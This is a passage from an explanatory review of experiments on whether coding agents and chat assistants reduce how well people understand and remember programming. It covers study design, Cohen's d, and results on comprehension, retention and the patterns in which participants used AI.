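| Extension task | 85 | 70 |
| New task without AI | 30 | 60 |
| Retention test after a week | 35 | 70 |
| Self-report (predicted score on the new task) | 80 | 55 |

A researcher who used only recall and the extension task would put Nadia well ahead, with an average of 87.5% to Omar's 60%. The new task and the retention test would instead put Omar ahead, with an average of 65% to Nadia's 32.5%. They tie on stating the purpose. Nadia would also look better if the researcher asked how well they expected to do without AI, but she overestimated her score by 50 points, while Omar underestimated his by 5.

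Nadia's lead on the extension task may not come from better understanding, because she started with a complete program, while Omar may have had to repair his before he could add anything. To judge who learned more, it makes more sense to choose a test that fits the purpose than to average all the tests, because the average depends on how many tests of each kind the researcher included. If the question is whether they could build something else without AI, the new task matters most, and Omar did better on it.

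### What can distort the comparison

The groups in an experiment may differ in skill before it starts. Random assignment evens this out on average, but small groups can still differ by chance. In Wyrich and colleagues' survey, only six of the 25 experiments that gave each participant a single condition balanced the groups by experience or skill. Testing participants beforehand helps researchers account for these differences. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people without AI before and after a phase in which they could use it. Balepur and colleagues instead gave a quiz on web programming at the start and adjusted for the scores in their analysis.

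Even when researchers randomly assign the kind of help users get, users still decide how much thinking to leave to the AI. If those who ask for explanations learn more, it may be because they were already keener to learn. Fan therefore separates the kind of help researchers assign from the mental work users do.

Participants may also use AI secretly. If people in a comparison group do this while building their programs, the difference between the groups may shrink, and if anyone does it during the final test, their score no longer measures unaided ability. Fan cites data from an online learning platform where, after ChatGPT's release, scores on supervised retention tests fell while unsupervised scores rose. To discourage secret use, Balepur and colleagues gave the comparison group a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only short, general examples. Everyone then used this chatbot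 for the extension task. This makes cheating less tempting, but the experiment compares two kinds of AI help and can't show how either group would do without any.

If an agent gives its users better starting code, the whole group can have Nadia's advantage on the extension task. Researchers can adjust for this by comparing people whose first programs were equally good, but the adjustment can introduce a new bias. Someone who wrote an excellent program largely by hand is probably a strong programmer, while an agent can help almost anyone produce one. The adjusted comparison may therefore be between strong programmers who worked by hand and average ones who used the agent, which would make the agent look worse for learning than it is. Adjusting for prior skill reduces this bias, but only to the extent that researchers have measured skill well. They could also give everyone the same program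 to extend, but then they would no longer be testing whether people understand their own.

Each user's program is different, so the questions about it have to be different too. Balepur and colleagues had GPT-5.2 fill in question templates from each user's code and write wrong answer options. A model might mark the wrong answer as correct or make the right one easy to spot. To check whether the right answers were easy to spot, the researchers had two students answer 12 questions without seeing the code. The students got 38% right, when guessing would give about 50%, so the wording did not seem to reveal the answers, though 12 questions is a small sample. A user with a simple program may also get easier questions than one with a complicated program, and the researchers asked nothing about features a user hadn't attempted.

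A test given only at the end of a session can't show how much people will remember later. Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, asked participants the same ten questions straight after a programming session and 48 hours later. Three people marked the answers without knowing who had used AI. Repeating the questions makes it easy to see what people forgot, but the first test also gives them practice at remembering, which may raise their later scores. Researchers could avoid this by testing some participants only after the delay, but they would need more people.

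Participants also tend to know much more about programming than the clinic manager does. Just over half of the experiments in Wyrich and colleagues' survey used only students, and the computer science students in Balepur and colleagues' study reported an average of 5.4 years' coding experience. A tracing test might be so hard for the manager that she would score close to zero both before and after months of vibe coding, and it would then miss whatever she had learned. Wyrich and colleagues describe an older experiment by Gilmore and Green that tested non-programmers by presenting the comprehension questions as crimes for a detective to solve. A researcher could similarly use ordinary words to ask the manager about swapping the checks: "If the site looked at missed appointments before it looked at the time, who would pay more?"

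### How large is the difference?

Researchers often report the difference between two groups as a standardised effect size, which lets them compare results from tests with different scales. The usual measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) ÷ s, where s = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ − 2)].

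M₁ and M₂ are the averages, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how widely each group's scores are spread.

Suppose 20 people who used a coding agent average 62% on a comprehension test, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Another 20 who wrote their own code average 71%, with a standard deviation of 16. Because the groups are the same size, s is √[(14² + 16²) ÷ 2], or about 15.0, and

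d = (62 − 71) ÷ 15.0 = −0.60.

The agent users scored 0.6 standard deviations lower, which falls between the conventional benchmarks for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8). If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who wrote their own code would outscore a randomly chosen agent user about 66% of the time.

These labels can mislead because d depends on who takes part. If participants had similar skills and the standard deviation were only 7.5 points, the same 9-point difference would give a d of −1.2. Two equal values of d also don't mean equal losses of learning if one comes from a recall test and the other from a new task.

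The result is also very uncertain because each group had only 20 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.23 to 0.03, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero. Fan recommends that studies of everyday AI use by students plan for effects of 0.1 to 0.2, which would take samples in the thousands. Even a simple experiment needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. The largest experiment in Wyrich and colleagues' survey had 277 participants, and half of the experiments had 34 or fewer.

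## What the experiments on learning have found

Experiments on learning to program with AI have mostly been too small to detect small effects reliably. Four had between 52 and 69 participants each. In three, people who used AI understood or remembered less afterwards. The fourth, a three-week study of children, found no loss.

### Understanding a game that an agent wrote

Balepur and colleagues analysed data from 54 computer science students at two US colleges. The students had 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a row or column. The page also had to be centred and show whose turn it was.

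The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two assistants, both running on GPT-4.1. The first was a coding agent that edited the student's files, showed each proposed edit for approval and summarised what it had done. The other was a chatbot limited to short, general examples, so its users wrote most of the code themselves.

Agent users finished faster and met more of the 15 requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own program and could see only the parts of it quoted in the questions.

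| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

The plain averages are about 67% for agent users and 84% for chatbot users. The widest gap (Cohen's d of about 1.9) was in recognising their own code, where agent users did little better than guessing. This gap is weak evidence about understanding, because people tend to remember what they typed. The gap in stating what a piece of code is for (d = 0.83) is more worrying. One such question was about the function that makes the displayed board match the game's current state.

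The groups scored almost the same on questions about what a change to the code would do. For example, students had to work out that the status message would stop updating if someone changed its label in one file but not the other. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how their website behaved but not its code. If the second explanation is right, agent users lost less of the knowledge the clinic manager would need than the averages suggest. But each student answered at most three such questions, too few to show which explanation is right.

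The students had a fair idea of how much they understood. Agent users reported weaker understanding than chatbot users, and across both groups these ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. Yet even the students who had used the chatbot preferred an agent for future tasks, rating it 3.9 out of 5 compared with 2.7 for the chatbot.

### Better code to start from, but less understanding of it

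In the extension task, students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, colour the symbols and add a reset button, with only the chatbot to help them. The two groups did about equally well, which is surprising if understanding one's code makes it easier to change.

To find out why, Balepur and colleagues used regression, which estimates how a score varies with several things at once. The type of assistant, the student's score on the background quiz, and the interaction between the two accounted for only about 5% of the variation in extension scores. Adding the score on the original game and the comprehension score raised this to 34% according to the paper's text, but 22% according to a figure caption. Students with higher scores on either tended to do better on the extension task.

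A second analysis splits the agent's overall effect on extension scores into parts. In points out of 100, the estimates are:

overall effect = 17.7 (through the starting code) − 20.4 (through comprehension) + 6.5 (everything else) = 3.8

Each of the first two parts is the product of two estimates. For example, if using the agent raised the score on the original game by 30 points, and each of those points was associated with 0.6 more points on the extension task, the starting code would contribute 18 points. The comprehension part is negative because agent users understood less, and students who understood less did worse.

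The starting code matters partly because of how the researchers marked the task. One rule required the A symbols to be red, and a game automatically failed it if clicking a square placed no symbol. Chatbot users with unfinished games therefore had to repair them before they could earn some of the marks. Most agent users had a working game but knew less about it.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The researchers could randomly assign the assistants but not how well participants understood the code. Strong programmers may both understand the code and extend it well without the understanding causing the success, and a 12-question background quiz can only partly correct for that. The 95% interval for the overall effect runs from −16 to 24 points, so the agent could have helped or hindered considerably.

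Using the agent also hid differences in skill. Students with stronger backgrounds built better games with the chatbot, but background made little difference to games built with the agent, even though it still predicted comprehension. In the ETH Zurich experiment, by contrast, students who knew more computer science did build better applications with AI. This is probably because they had to describe what they wanted in their own words, while the students building zic-zac-zoe could paste in written requirements, as agent users did in about 79% of their prompts.

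### Learning an unfamiliar library

Knowing less about one program might not matter much if users still picked up skills they could use elsewhere. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether they do. The study's 52 developers used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write the complete answer.

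They then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic's summary of the research, which was done at the company, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. The effect size was 0.74. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

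The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one in the AI group, and had to fix them. Some errors came from misunderstanding how Trio schedules tasks, so fixing them meant learning something the quiz tested. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers hadn't planned to compare question types. If the explanation is right, an agent that fixes every error before the user sees it also takes away some of the best practice for finding faults.

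In the first two pilot studies, 35% and then about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI secretly used it. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Without these changes, the main experiment would probably have found a smaller difference between the groups.

The session took about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last. The developers also had less reason to learn Trio than they would have had if they needed it at work. Anthropic expects coding agents to have a larger effect than this chat assistant because they leave even less for the user to do.

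### What students remembered two days later

Bergh and Vassar included a delayed test. They analysed results from 55 computer science students, mostly beginners, who had 30 minutes to write three short functions in the language C. The 29 students in the AI group could use ChatGPT-4.5, and the other 26 could use Google with its AI features turned off.

The AI group averaged 89% on the tasks and the Google group 69%. On ten open questions about the work, the AI group averaged 41% immediately afterwards and the Google group 53%. Two days later, the averages were 39% and 52%. Both groups forgot little, with no significant difference between them. The gap therefore seems to have arisen because the AI group took in less during the session.

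One question asked students to recall a line of code they had submitted. Immediately afterwards, 48% of the AI group and 85% of the Google group recalled one accurately. After two days, the gap had narrowed, to 45% and 65%. But the share who couldn't recall even part of a line rose from 24% to 41% in the AI group and stayed at 4% in the Google group. These results come from a single question, and the researchers ran no statistical test on it.

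The Google group also spent longer on the tasks, about 24 minutes versus 16 for the ChatGPT group. They may have remembered more because they thought harder, because they spent more time looking at the code, or both. The researchers chose not to adjust for time, since saving time is part of what ChatGPT does.

The test covered general programming concepts as well as details of the submitted code, but students didn't have to write a new program, so the results are better evidence about memory of the work than about transferable skill. Students in the AI group considered 45% of the code their own on average, compared with 81% in the Google group.

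### Children who used AI and did no worse

Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) reported a more encouraging result in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*. Their 69 participants were aged 10 to 17 and had never written text-based code, though most had used Scratch or a similar system in which children build programs by joining blocks. They learned Python in 90-minute sessions over three weeks. For 33 of them, the learning website included Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned descriptions into code.

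In training, each child had up to 45 writing tasks, and after each one had to change the resulting program without AI. The children also took the later tests without AI.

| Task | With Codex in training | Without Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs during training (Codex available) | 80% | 44% |
| Changing programs during training | 66% | 58% |
| Writing programs a day after training | 61% | 63% |
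| Changing programs a day after training | 60% | 59% |
| Writing programs a week later | 59% | 50% |
| Changing programs a week later | 48% | 35% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The experiment was too small to establish that the groups learned equally well, but it showed no sign that using Codex hindered the children's learning.

More thoughtful use of AI doesn't seem to explain this. About a third of the children's prompts were exact copies of the task description. When they used Codex on a task, they submitted its code unchanged about half the time.

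The exercise that followed each writing task is a better explanation. A child who had pasted in a working program had to change it by hand within minutes, which was hard to do without reading it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that Codex replaced the difficult job of writing a program from nothing with the easier one of using and changing an existing program, which is an established way to teach beginners. They also point out that the children may have learned Python from the exercises themselves.

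This experiment differed in other ways from the three that found a loss. Instructors marked each submission and explained mistakes. The children had weeks to practise and could skip a task only after spending a minimum time on it. The Codex group reached 91% of the training tasks, compared with 79% for the comparison group, so they may have gained from covering more material. The comparison group often struggled, and struggling may have taught these beginners less than it taught Shen and Tamkin's experienced developers.

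The experiment can't separate these explanations, because both groups did the exercises and received the feedback. Separating them would take another group that used Codex without changing anything by hand afterwards.

These children resemble the clinic manager more than the participants in the other three experiments do, since none of those experiments recruited adults without programming training. But any benefit went mainly to children who already understood the basic ideas. Among those who scored higher on a Scratch test at the start, the Codex group averaged 86% on writing programs in the final test, and the comparison group averaged 63%. Among those who scored lower, the averages were 34% and 36%. A beginner like the manager might therefore gain little, even from well-designed lessons.

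Bergh and Vassar cite a meta-analysis in which students with AI finished programming tasks faster and scored higher on them, but showed no significant advantage in learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also reports that AI's effect on unaided ability varies a lot with how the interaction is designed, and it does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

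### Whether asking for explanations helps

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of the AI group and sorted nearly everyone into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
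| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the 67% of the group without AI. The twelve in the first three rows, who left the thinking to AI, averaged about 33%, so on these figures they account for all of the AI group's lower average. However, the participants chose their own way of working, and Anthropic does not claim that the patterns caused the scores. The 86% also comes from only two people.

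The results from Balepur and colleagues seem to suggest the opposite. The six agent users who asked for an explanation of the code had the lowest average comprehension score, 63.5%. The nine who put code terms in their prompts had the highest, 74.3%. One of the nine wrote, "Broadcast statusMessage to a p tag under the h1 tag", which names the exact parts of the page involved. The 25 who copied the requirements into their prompts averaged 65.4%, and the five who went back and forth about errors averaged 69.2%.

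This comparison is very weak. The highest and lowest averages differ by only about 1.3 questions out of 12. The groups also overlap, because each student was counted in every category they had used. Of the 27 agent users, 25 copied requirements, so at least four of the six who asked for explanations also copied requirements. Requests for explanation made up only about 5% of the 152 prompts, or roughly one for each student who made them. In the published example, the student first asked the agent to explain the whole project.

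The two experiments conflict much less than they seem to. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 21 of the 25 people with usable recordings asked for at least one explanation, and the other four asked only for code. So all eight people in the second and third rows of the table must have asked for an explanation, and they still did badly. In both experiments, a single request for an explanation did not guarantee understanding. The people who did well in Shen and Tamkin's experiment kept asking about ideas or about code they had just received, and many of them did the programming themselves.

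The tests also differ. Shen and Tamkin's quiz covered the ideas behind Trio, so a good answer to a conceptual question would help directly. Balepur and colleagues asked about details of the student's own program, which a general overview of the project might leave out. People can also ask for an explanation because they are already confused. The six students had slightly higher background scores than the other groups, so they weren't weaker programmers overall, but this particular program may have confused them.

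Code terms in a prompt are just as hard to interpret. A student who writes "under the h1 tag" has to work out where the message belongs, and that effort may teach something, but only someone who already knows the page's structure can write such a prompt. The clinic manager could perhaps get some of the same benefit by saying in ordinary words which part of the site should change and what should stay the same, though none of these experiments tested that.

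Dialogue with an AI can also fail to teach. One student in the experiment by Bergh and Vassar asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give only hints and questions. The exchange was repetitive and contradictory, and the student ran out of time on the second task. About half of the AI group pasted in the task and accepted the answer, while the other half wrote code and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar didn't compare how much the two halves remembered, which would have been a useful test of Shen and Tamkin's patterns.

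Outside the laboratory, Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to in-person competitions that prohibit AI. The results were consistent with competitions admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding those who use it to avoid practising. The sample is much larger, but nobody assigned these users a way of working, so the study has the same weakness as the comparison of patterns.

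### Reading the agent's changes

Users can also learn, in principle, by reviewing what the agent does. Balepur and colleagues found that the seven students who at some point approved changes file by file averaged 77.7% on comprehension, compared with 61.5% for the six who let some changes through automatically by sending another prompt before deciding on them. The students who reviewed file by file also had stronger backgrounds, scoring 71% on the first quiz compared with 60%, but adjusting for this did not change the direction of the result.

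Even the students who carefully reviewed the agent's changes scored below the chatbot users' average. Reading an agent's changes may teach less than writing the code. The students also had little incentive to read the changes, because they could see whether the game worked. One admitted to rarely reviewing anything, despite knowing this would be harmful in the long run.

The form of the code may matter too. Agent users tended to understand their main file better when it was shorter and had fewer comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect what the program does. But some students said comments helped them see where to add new features, so it would be premature to ask an agent to leave them out. It seems more sensible to ask it to add only what was requested. In one student's game, the agent had added unrequested styling to the board.

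A second agent that reviews the work might point out what the user missed, but none of these experiments included one, so they provide no evidence on whether people learn anything from reading several agents' objections.

### Tools designed to teach

Most coding assistants aim to finish the task, so poor learning with them doesn't show that AI help necessarily leads to poor learning. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a trial comparing a system built for learning with two other assistants. Immediate learning gains were larger with this system than with an ordinary assistant (effect size 0.56, 95% interval 0.10 to 1.05). Its advantage over a model acting as a teacher was 0.34 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.82), which could be due to chance, so a simple instruction to teach may provide some of the same benefit. This trial was separate from the paper's study of competitive programming, and immediate gains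 don't show what people will remember.

Anthropic mentions existing products with similar aims, including Claude Code's Learning and Explanatory modes and ChatGPT's Study Mode, but its experiment didn't test them. Researchers have proposed stricter designs. Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that a tool could ask learners to put shuffled lines of generated code in the right order, or answer a question about the code, before they can use it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that an agent could respond to a copied requirement by asking the user to review the code and rewrite the request more precisely.

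Such tools would have to work despite users' impatience. Five of the students with the restricted chatbot tried to trick it into writing their code, and another complained that it was useless. The students with this chatbot still understood their programs better on average, so the restriction seems to have worked. But they had agreed to take part in an experiment, and a vibe coder who finds a tool annoying can switch to another one.

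The clinic manager could use the exercise from the children's lessons without any special tool. When the agent finishes the late-cancellation rule, she could open a test copy of the site, predict who would pay if the limit were 48 hours instead of 24, and then change the number herself. If she couldn't find the number, she could ask the agent where it is but still change it herself.
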